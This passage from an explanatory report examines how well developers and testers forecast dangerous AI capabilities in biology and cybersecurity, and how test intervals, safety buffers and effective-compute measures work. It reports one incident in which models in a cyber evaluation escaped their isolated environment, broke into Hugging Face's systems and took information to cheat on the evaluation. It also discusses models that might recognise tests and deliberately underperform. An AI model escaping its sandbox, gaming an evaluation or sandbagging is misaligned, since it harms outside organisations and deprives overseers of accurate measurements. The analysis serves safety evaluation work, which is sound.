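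Automation might also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%. Few people who wanted to make a weapon would have access to such a laboratory, but the example shows that the practical difficulty found in the 2025 trial could decrease.

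The trial also left out some of the difficulty, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because they tested novices with ordinary chat tools. People with more training might have recognized the wrong answers and gained more from the right ones.

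### Wrong in the other direction

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The table compares the median forecasts with the actual results.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
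| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The experts in the earlier survey predicted that models would learn virology much later than they did, whereas these forecasters greatly overestimated how useful models would be. Moving every predicted date earlier wouldn't correct for expert error, because the errors went in opposite directions for two skills that sound closely related. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they underestimated the difficulty of work that is routine to them, but the groups were too small to be sure that their accuracy differed.

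In this second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though o3 had already reached the test score that, according to the first survey, would raise it to 1.5%. The respondents were different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, but the high score doesn't seem to have alarmed them as predicted. After they learned the results of the trial, the median fell to 0.2%.

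Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters to predict the results if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the group with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the result were 25% with models and 5% without, the forecasters would put the risk of an outbreak at about 0.7%. Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with newer models, so the forecast of slow improvement is untested.

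### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls its position a "zone of ambiguity" because its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, and a pass is weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could give a novice dangerous help. Suppose also that 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones would pass a knowledge test. A failure would lower the tester's estimate to about 2%, but a pass would raise it only to about 22%. Failures were once common and reassuring, but now that models usually pass, the result barely changes the tester's estimate.

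A harder written test can restore the difference until models pass that too. Eventually someone has to test what people can do with a model in a laboratory, which takes much longer. Nearly eight months passed between the first session of the trial by Hong and colleagues and the publication of their results. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the participants were still working. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, the newest models could do far longer software tasks than any available when the trial began. At the doubling rates METR measured since 2023 and since 2024, time horizons on such tasks would have grown by a factor of 3.5 to 6.3 over those eight months. Models' biological skill may not have improved at the same pace, but the trial can't show whether it did.

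Hong and colleagues suggest improving the trial with larger pilot studies or more time for participants to finish, but either change would delay the result further. A bigger trial could detect a smaller effect, but it would need more people and laboratory space.

Even a fast and precise trial would need an agreed threshold for how much uplift is too much, but Hong and colleagues note that experts have no consensus on what counts as meaningful help for a novice. If a perfect trial had shown in 2025 that models multiplied the success rate by exactly 1.4, some people would have called that a dangerous capability and others a minor convenience, so they would still have disagreed about when models crossed the threshold.

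Anthropic has dealt with the ambiguity about help to people with modest resources by keeping its precautionary safeguards in place. It judges novel weapons separately. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

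It may be just as hard to predict when AI will reach that threshold. In August 2026, researchers used specialized AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. CSIS observes that this took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work, so it is weak evidence that a novice could soon do something similar. It is better evidence that AI can help an already capable laboratory do more.

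Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's center on AI and security, said in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows exactly how fast AI capabilities in biology will advance. The record since 2023 supports his view, though people have been as uncertain about current capabilities as about future ones. If they can't agree on whether AI has already crossed a threshold, they can't judge whether a forecast of when it would do so was accurate.

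### A trend in cyber skill

Cybersecurity lacks most of the hurdles that make biology hard to measure. Because a cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, a model can carry it out itself, and a tester can see whether it breaks into a simulated network. CSIS adds that developers train models heavily on code and reward skills that are easy to check, which is one reason cyber skill has advanced faster than skill in other dangerous areas.

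AISI measures this progress with a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained computer systems. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

Estimates of the trend quickly went out of date. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate turns a horizon of 16 minutes into 45 minutes, while the second turns it into about an hour and a half. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

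AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out, so the estimate probably described past progress well. But the check could not show that the next two models would depart from the trend.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, also found that progress has sped up, though its exact rates differ from the other group's. It tested models with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

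By May 2026, AISI was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens of text, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate the horizon. The limit keeps results comparable across models but understates what the newest ones can do. AISI could therefore tell that the models were ahead of the trend, but not how far ahead they were or whether they had started a new trend.

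### Whole attacks

A real cyberattack involves many actions in sequence, so AISI built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out an entire attack. The first, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps against a small company network with weak defenses.

Models had been improving on the separate skills for some time. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level security exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 soon completed it in 2 of 10.

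AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on The Last Ones reliably. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the newer checkpoint was better, and AISI concluded that it was.

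A small gain in reliability may be enough to produce such a change. Under the same simple assumptions as the earlier 20-step example, a model that gets each of the 32 steps right about 96% of the time would finish three attempts in ten, and one that gets each step right about 98% of the time would finish six in ten.

Testers could see this improvement coming to some extent, because they also counted how many steps the models completed in failed attempts. At the largest budget AISI used, 100 million tokens, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed about 22 steps on average. A model that regularly reaches step 22 is closer to finishing than one that stops at step 5, even if neither has ever finished. Schaeffer and colleagues recommended this kind of partial credit, which is missing from biology tests that record only success or failure. Biologists can collect it too, as the wet-lab trial did by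 recording results for each step.

AISI responded by building harder ranges. In December 2026 it reported results on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

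The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). At AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, the length of the tasks models could do would have slightly more than doubled while the range was being built. So even in cybersecurity, where running a test takes hours, preparing a good one can take longer than models take to become able to solve it.

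These ranges have an important weakness as evidence because they contained no human defenders, who might have stopped the same models. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally prevent models from helping with attacks. However, AISI described the Zero Energy results as a floor on what the two models can do.

Events outside the tests make it harder to dismiss the results as artificial. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The case is little evidence of how often such an attack would succeed, but it shows that the models could break into a real company's working network as well as a simulated one.

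### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI's ratings rose quickly over the same period. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, from February 2026, the company treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at that level.

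The two ratings were about seven months apart. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack about six weeks before the second, so a serious incident had already happened when the company first declared that one of its models had reached the top level.

A company's rating depends on where it draws the line and how cautious it is, so the seven months don't measure how fast the skill grew. Independent tests do suggest the change was large. The security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 226 challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34 (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the year's progress a "major step change" in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

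General capability rose steadily, without a similar leap. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the earlier rate of 17, so someone watching only the general index would not have noticed anything unusual.

A model can go from never completing a long attack to always completing it after only a modest rise in underlying ability, as with any task that has many steps. Zero Energy alone therefore doesn't show that cyber skill was improving faster than general ability. The time horizon is better evidence, because it combines many tasks of different lengths and still exceeded its trend.

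Cyber skill may have been following programming skill rather than the general average. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% time horizon on software tasks had been doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own February figure for cyber tasks. If the two keep moving together, developers could use programming results to predict cyber results. This would help when tests are slow to build, but the forecast would still fail whenever progress in programming sped up.

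### What the two records support

Progress in cybersecurity partly supports the idea that dangerous skills arrive unpredictably. Testers could see models getting further through an attack, so the skill did not appear without warning, as the rocket does in Amodei's comparison with cars. But testers underestimated the rate of progress, and after they revised their trend, the next models exceeded the revised trend too. Someone who allowed for a possible speed-up could have prepared for it without knowing the date.

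Biology is harder to fit into the argument. Experts were badly wrong about when models would match virologists on a written test, which is the kind of mistake to expect if Amodei's third step is true. But the more important question is when a model could substantially help someone make a weapon, and there is no agreed date for that to compare a forecast with. The results so far therefore do little to show whether the third step is true of biological weapons.

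The difference comes largely from whether the model or a person does the dangerous work. In a cyber test, the model usually finishes within hours, and the tester can repeat the attempt ten times. In a biological test, a person has to work for several weeks, and the outcome depends on that person's skill as well as the model's. If robotic laboratories let models run more experiments themselves, biological tests could become more like cyber tests, and the danger could grow faster too.

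Two fields are too few to establish a general rule about dangerous capabilities. People also chose to watch these two because they were already worried about them, and surprises get more attention than capabilities that appear when expected. The two records aren't independent, because the same few companies' models appear in both, and one unusually strong generation of models can make forecasts in both fields wrong at once.

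Both records also track skill by date instead of by training compute. AISI's doubling times are in months, and the biological results compare models by when they became available. If cyber skill grew faster because developers began using compute faster, it might still have grown steadily relative to compute, and tests spaced by compute would have kept up. If better training methods caused the speed-up, the same spacing could have left testers further behind.

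## How test intervals and safety buffers work

AISI's estimates of how fast AI cyber capabilities were growing went out of date within months. A developer that tests on a schedule hopes to avoid relying on such estimates, but whether it can depends on the time between tests and how much warning they give before dangerous capabilities appear.

### The 2023 protocol

Anthropic designed its first schedule, in September 2023, to stop a model from passing a capability threshold while nobody was testing it. The company expected this to be difficult. Developers train models in a few discrete sizes, and a serious test takes a long time because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first.

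The protocol combined a test interval with a safety buffer. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also make the tests easy enough to give a positive result before a model was dangerous, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two points. If a model would become dangerous at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the tests should first give a positive result at 10²⁵ FLOP. The buffer was larger than the interval so that training could safely continue during testing.

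Testers could start with a quick test, such as a set of multiple-choice questions, and run the thorough tests only if the model did well. Anthropic also promised to run tests every three months, whether or not compute had grown, because better fine-tuning and tools can improve an existing model.

Anthropic warned that performance may not rise in proportion to compute in the middle of a training run, so tests on checkpoints needed extra care. It promised to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them, and thought that at higher safety levels it might give them the full fine-tuning of a finished model.

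If a test result was positive, Anthropic would activate stronger safeguards or, if they weren't ready, pause training. The protocol also covered failures in testing. If a model had already become dangerous during training, Anthropic would investigate why and change the policy, perhaps by testing more often. If Anthropic found that a released model could pass tests it had earlier failed, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that, because of the buffer, it usually wouldn't need to withdraw the model altogether. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

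Four months earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had also proposed tests at regular intervals during training. It recommended testing older models and small experimental ones before a large run begins, to look for harmful trends. After a worrying result, developers should find out why the capability emerged and change the training to address the cause. A superficial change might lower the model's test score without removing the danger, and the developer would then no longer have a warning.

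### What the interval and buffer guarantee

Let W be the effective compute at which a model first triggers the tests, and bW the effective compute at which it becomes dangerous. The developer tests each time effective compute has grown by a factor of r. In the worst case, one test takes place just before the model reaches W and finds nothing. The next takes place just before rW and gives a positive result. The model can then still grow by this factor before it is dangerous:

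headroom = bW / rW = b / r

With Anthropic's numbers, the headroom is 6/4, or 1.5. A developer would usually have more headroom than this. If W is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the headroom is at least 3 half the time.

Converting these factors into time requires the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 · ln x / ln g months to grow by a factor of x. Amodei said that available computation grows eightfold a year. If effective compute grows at the same rate, Anthropic's tests are 8 months apart and the worst-case headroom lasts about 2.3 months.

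Effective compute may grow much faster than that. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic roughly estimated that it grew an average of 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. That figure is the product of 4.2-fold growth from additional computing power, 2.8-fold from more efficient algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after the main training. At that rate, the tests would be 4.7 months apart and the headroom would last about six weeks.

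The next table shows how the choice of interval affects the result. It keeps the buffer at 6 and assumes eightfold growth a year.

| Test interval | Time between tests | Worst-case headroom | How long the headroom lasts | Tests in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4 months | 3x | 6.3 months | 6 |
| 4x | 8 months | 1.5x | 2.3 months | 3 |
| 6x | 10.3 months | none | no time | 2 or 3 |

Shortening the test interval from 4x to 2x doubles the number of tests but nearly triples the time available to respond. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that it might test at every doubling once models reached higher safety levels. However, each additional round takes a lot of expert time. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) repeats Anthropic's advice that experts should spend more than 100 hours with a model to understand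 what it can do in a single field.

A developer could also get 3x headroom by keeping the 4x interval and doubling the buffer to 12x. It would do no extra testing but would have to act sooner. At eightfold annual growth, the model would reach the warning level about 14 months before it became dangerous, instead of 10. If the safeguards weren't ready by then, the developer would have to pause while the model was still far from dangerous.

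Requiring tests every three months makes the protocol stricter than the 4x interval alone. At eightfold growth a year, effective compute grows only about 1.7x in three months. If the developer has an up-to-date model to test each time, the worst-case headroom is then about 3.6x, which lasts more than seven months.

### Inside a single training run

These calculations assume steady growth from year to year, but a developer may increase compute by a large factor in one run. Within a run at constant speed, compute grows by the same amount each day. A 90-day run that ends at six times the warning level, where the danger begins, would pass the warning level on day 15 and reach four times that level on day 60. A developer that tested just before day 15 and found nothing would test again around day 60, with 30 days left in the run.

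Thirty days is hardly enough time. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that testing and the decision based on it should ideally take about a month. That would leave the developer no time to prepare safeguards, although it could still stop the run.

A larger run leaves less time to respond. If the 90-day run ended at 60 times the warning level, it would reach four times that level on day 6 and the danger level on day 9. The developer would still have 1.5x headroom, but only three days to respond. Two companies with the same test interval and safety buffer can therefore have very different amounts of time to respond.

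A developer could solve this by pausing the run at each test until the results are in. It would then only need to test before the model became dangerous, however quickly compute was growing. But the earlier example of a run on ten thousand chips took about 29 days, so a month-long pause would double its length and leave the chips idle unless the company had other work for them.

### Improvements after training

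The headroom also has to cover improvements that users or thieves make to a finished model. In 2024, Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements tripled effective compute each year, which is about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. Three months of improvements would use up most of the worst-case headroom of 1.5x, and six months would exceed it.

Some companies make no explicit allowance for later improvements to a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 10% on this criterion. The company repeated its risk assessments periodically and when the technology changed, but gave no safety margin, confidence level or forecast. According to the review, this is a particular problem for reasoning models, because people can often get better results from them by using more computation per answer.

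### When a test gives the wrong answer

The guarantee fails if the first test above the warning level misses the skill. With a 4x interval, the second test might not come until the model has almost 16 times the warning level of compute, far beyond the danger level of 6 times. If a test misses the skill one time in five, a model could therefore become dangerous unnoticed one time in five. With a 2x interval, at least two tests take place within the buffer. If their errors are independent, both miss the skill only one time in 25, but they may fail for the same reason, such as using the same badly chosen tasks.

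Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of imperfect tests. They put all dangers on one scale, from mild to severe, and took the most severe danger that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous an AI system is. The estimate can be too low but never too high, because they assume there are no false alarms. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, then:

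P(tests miss the crossing) = e^(−λ(y − y\*))

Here y is how dangerous the system really is, y\* is the threshold and λ is the sensitivity of the tests. A system two units above the threshold goes unnoticed 37% of the time if λ is 0.5, and about 2% of the time if λ is 2.

Bova and colleagues illustrated this with a scale from 0 to 10, on which AI becomes one unit more dangerous at each time step. They compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The table gives the chance that the tests never detect a system crossing the threshold, and the average delay when they do detect it.

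| Situation | More sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5, equally good tests at every level | Almost never miss it, 0.5 steps late | Miss it just under 10% of the time, 1.5 steps late |
| Threshold at 5, weak tests above level 6 | Miss it about 10% of the time, just under 0.5 steps late | Miss it 40% of the time, 1.27 steps late |
| Threshold in the range with weak tests | Miss it over 80% of the time, about 1 step late | Miss it over 80% of the time, about 1 step late |

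In the second situation, the average delay for the less sensitive tests falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because the average leaves out the 40% of cases that they never detect. A company that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past problems could likewise mistake a loss of sensitivity for an increase in speed.

Even short delays matter when there is little headroom. As a rough illustration, suppose that one unit of danger corresponds to a doubling of effective compute. A delay of half a unit then equals a 1.4x increase in effective compute, which is almost all of Anthropic's worst-case headroom, and a delay of 1.5 units equals a 2.8x increase.

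The second situation also shows why a developer needs tests for dangers beyond the threshold, since only harder tests can reveal the problem if a model gets past the tests near the threshold. But a developer that builds only tests for severe dangers will not see its models approaching the threshold, and may cut its spending on tests because nothing seems to be happening. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests slightly beyond what current models can do and tests for more severe dangers.

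In another simulation, a company funds testing well at first, then cuts back under pressure from competitors. The early tests keep its estimates of the danger accurate until its models become too capable for those tests to measure. The estimates then quickly become much too low, just as the danger passes the threshold. The good early record could make the company overconfident.

All these figures are illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered applying the model to evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organization that tests AI models, but concluded that it is hard to work out a real test's sensitivity from its published results. The single scale is also a strong simplification, since an AI model may be excellent at cyberattacks and poor at biology. And the model doesn't include false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate how many unnecessary pauses a more cautious test would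 cause.

### The unknown distance to danger

Even a perfect test doesn't guarantee any headroom if the buffer is smaller than the developer believes. To set a 6x buffer, Anthropic had to predict how much more effective compute would take a model from the warning level to the danger level. This is a prediction about a specific skill, which Amodei describes as very difficult in step 2 of his argument.

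Under one threshold in its 2023 policy, Anthropic would apply its next level of safeguards to a model that succeeded half the time on a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. To get a warning at a sixth of that model's effective compute, the company had to know how often a model at that lower level would succeed.

How often a model with a sixth of the compute would succeed at the self-copying tasks depends on how quickly the skill improves with compute. Suppose the success rate follows the relation that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding scores. If the negative logarithm of the success rate halves with every fourfold increase in compute, the smaller model would succeed 18% of the time, but it would succeed less than 2% of the time if the logarithm halves with every doubling.

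A developer that expected the slower rate would set the test to trigger at 18%. If the faster rate turned out to be correct, a model at 18% would need only 2.4 times as much compute to reach 50%, which is less than the 4x interval. A model could then score just under 18% at one test and 65% at the next, crossing the 50% threshold between tests even though the developer kept to its schedule.

Setting a buffer is easier than making a forecast in one respect, because the developer only has to know that the danger isn't too close, not exactly where it begins. If the true distance is 20x instead of 6x, the developer may pause too early, but it won't be caught by surprise. The developer can also allow for error by testing more often. If the true buffer might be only half the estimate, a developer that estimates 6x can count on only 3x. A 4x interval is then too long, but a 2x interval still leaves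 1.5x headroom.

A developer needs evidence even to claim that a dangerous capability is at least a certain distance away. The fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues reached at most 4.3x ahead, short of a 6x buffer, and they covered ordinary skills that the researchers could later check.

### Why Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. It couldn't predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It removed the requirement from its policy that month because the science of evaluations was not mature enough for it to specify an exact buffer size.

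Anthropic replaced the buffer with a broader judgment. The company would have to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, and informally estimate how the model's test results would change before the next full round of tests. If a model was only just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than a 4x increase until safeguards were ready. This is a sensible way to use a rough forecast, since a model close to danger needs a shorter interval between tests. However, outsiders can no longer calculate the headroom, because it depends on Anthropic's private estimates.

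The 2024 policy also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent rounds had left staff too little time to improve the tests. A commentator quoted in the forum post *anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy* thought six months was fine for now. Once models were closer to being dangerous, though, the commentator would not want a company to rely on a safety buffer and a test from the past six months. The company should instead test the final model before release, even though this is costly, delays the release and gives the company a reason to rush.

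### The case for continuity

A developer that doesn't know exactly how close its models are to dangerous capabilities might still justify a test schedule if it had good reason to think that capabilities grow without large jumps. In 2025, Google DeepMind made *approximate continuity* an explicit assumption of its approach to safety. This is the assumption that general AI capability will not jump sharply as long as inputs such as computation and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if those inputs grew quickly.

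Anthropic thought testing without an established buffer carried minimal risk in 2024 because capabilities were improving more smoothly with scale, but it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute a very crude proxy for risk, but does not expect the relationship between the two to break down abruptly. By contrast, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that even relatively small changes in model or dataset size can introduce new abilities and new ways of failing.

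Testing in small steps is much more useful if approximate continuity holds, because the developer can then learn something about the next model from each result. But approximate continuity is an assumption about general capability, which can rise steadily while a particular skill rises steeply, as cyber skill did with GPT-6 Astra.

Knowing that a skill grows continuously also doesn't tell a developer how fast it grows. In the self-copying example, the success rate rose smoothly at both rates of improvement, but the test schedule gave a warning in time at only one. To choose an interval, a developer needs an upper limit on how fast the skill can grow. It can estimate that limit if it has partial scores from earlier models, such as the number of steps completed in a failed attack, but not if those models all scored zero.

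Some evidence suggests that even general capability does not always improve continuously. Epoch found that reasoning models began with a one-off jump on broad measures of progress. A supporter of approximate continuity could reasonably reply that the jump was modest and that developers had put a new kind of effort into training. But the jump came from a change in technique, so this reply offers little help to someone setting a test interval in units of compute.

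### Limiting the size of each step

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) suggests that developers consider increasing the training compute of leading models by a factor of no more than about three at each step, and testing after every step. The aim is to find unexpected abilities while they have only partly emerged, when they may be easier to deal with. The guidance recommends especially thorough testing after a larger step, or when the amount of data or the number of parameters has at least doubled.

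Limiting each step in size to 3x is stricter than requiring a test every 3x. Under the testing rule, a developer could start a run 100 times larger than its last one and test checkpoints along the way, even though the run might pass them within days. Under the step limit, it would have to finish and test a model at each stage before starting the next. Testers would have a fully trained model to work with, and no larger run would be in progress while they tested it. With a 6x buffer, the 3x limit would leave 2x headroom in the worst case.

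Training smaller models along the way takes fairly little extra compute. If a developer trains each model from scratch with a third of the compute of the next, all the smaller models together use at most half as much compute as the largest (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …). If each step is 2x instead, they use at most as much as the largest. The delay may be a bigger problem. To increase compute 100-fold in steps of at most 3x, a developer has to train five successively larger models and run a round of tests after each.

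Such a limit would hardly slow a company that grows steadily. At eightfold growth a year, compute triples about every six months, so a company that trains two new leading models a year could stay within the limit. It would mainly affect a company trying to catch up with or overtake its rivals in a single leap, when testers also have the least time.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommends a related precaution, that developers train a smaller or weaker model if they aren't confident they can safely train one of the planned size. Barrett and colleagues say developers should increase scale gradually where appropriate. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring this when AI is approaching a danger threshold and recent models have proved more dangerous than they first seemed. A company that limited its scaling alone would risk falling behind, which is one argument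 for applying the limit to everyone.

A small increase in compute can produce a large increase in ability. If a threefold increase in compute takes a skill from harmless to dangerous, a developer that respects the limit will discover the danger only after it has trained the model. It can still withhold the model from the public, but it has to protect the weights from theft immediately.

### Skills that nobody tests for

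Tests can detect only the capabilities they cover, however often they are run. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its tests were not comprehensive. It had concentrated on the dangers that it expected first and could design reasonable tests for. A danger that arrived unexpectedly early, or that was hard to test for, could therefore go unnoticed even with short intervals between tests.

Cybersecurity shows how hard it is to decide in advance which skills need a threshold. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, with required safeguards for each. It listed cyberattacks separately as a capability to investigate, because the right threshold and safeguards weren't yet clear, and promised to test for cyber skill before or after a model's release. Less than two years later, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

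The same policy required Anthropic to argue that it had identified the most likely and serious ways people could misuse a model, and that it wasn't leaving any substantial risk untested. This at least makes someone look for gaps. Barrett and colleagues also recommend letting experts explore a model freely to find unexpected abilities, and tracking known risks that nobody can measure yet. Experts exploring freely can find a skill that isn't on any list, but if they find nothing, it is hard to know how reassuring that is.

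Testers can also miss a skill on their list if they don't draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It considered the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low. But such techniques can make a very large difference. One model that wrote out its working could do addition with less than a hundredth of the compute that GPT-3 needed. If a dangerous skill depended as heavily on a technique the testers had left out, a 6x buffer would be far too small.

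More frequent tests also help little against a model that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. Anthropic anticipated in 2023 that more advanced models might be able to hide their abilities this way. Bova and colleagues warn that developers could then conclude that their models were becoming safer when they were becoming more dangerous.

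## Whether compute is the right measure of when to test

A developer that spaces its tests by effective compute has to measure it. The developer can easily count the operations its chips perform, but working out how much improved techniques have added is harder. Some of the largest recent improvements came from techniques that use only a small part of the compute in a training run.

### Measuring effective compute

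In its 2023 policy, Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through test loss. The developer trains several models of different sizes with the same recipe and fits a scaling law to their losses. When it trains a model with a better recipe, it measures the new model's loss and uses the scaling law to calculate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss.

Suppose the old recipe follows the curve that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, and the last model tested used 10²¹ FLOP and had a loss of 2.353. The next model uses three times as much compute, which would bring the loss down to 2.227 with the old recipe. But the developer has also made its algorithms three times as efficient, so the loss turns out to be 2.108. The old recipe would have needed nine times as much compute to get there:

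growth in effective compute = (2.353 / 2.108)^20 ≈ 9

The exponent of 20 makes the result very sensitive to small errors. A 1% error in the measured loss changes the estimate of effective compute by about 22%. A fourfold increase in effective compute, which was Anthropic's whole test interval, corresponds to a fall in loss of less than 7%. The developer has to keep the test text and the way it is split into tokens the same, because changing either could shift the loss by a similar amount.

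Loss also leaves out a lot of what makes a model capable. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Everything they do to the model afterwards is *post-training*, which can make it much more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. In 2024 Anthropic redefined effective compute in terms of performance on relevant tasks, and planned to track it during pretraining using a mixture of data from fields such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question. It had no metric for fine-tuning and other elicitation techniques, so it measured their progress in months.

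### How fast algorithms improve

A developer can measure its gains from better algorithms after it has made them. To plan its tests, it also needs to know roughly how fast they will come, and estimates differ widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, on a different scale, and fitted this relation:

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

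Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a recipe. The estimate of how fast b rises comes from the leading models. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

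That figure is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which differs between the Llama generations. Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why they differ. They also got 9-fold a year when they followed the best recipes instead of the most capable models.

Other estimates are lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about 3-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates 3.5-fold from METR's time horizons. That calculation includes post-training, but it relies on only two model families to estimate how much compute helps.

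The next table shows what these rates would mean for a developer that triples its hardware compute every year and tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Source | Growth in effective compute per year | Time between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | Ho and colleagues, low end | 3x | 15 months |
| 3x | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 9x | 7.6 months |
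| 3.5x | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 10.5x | 7.1 months |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 18x | 5.8 months |
| 50x | Ho and colleagues, high end | 150x | 3.3 months |

There may be no single correct rate of algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared a modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gain from switching to the transformer therefore grew with the amount of compute.

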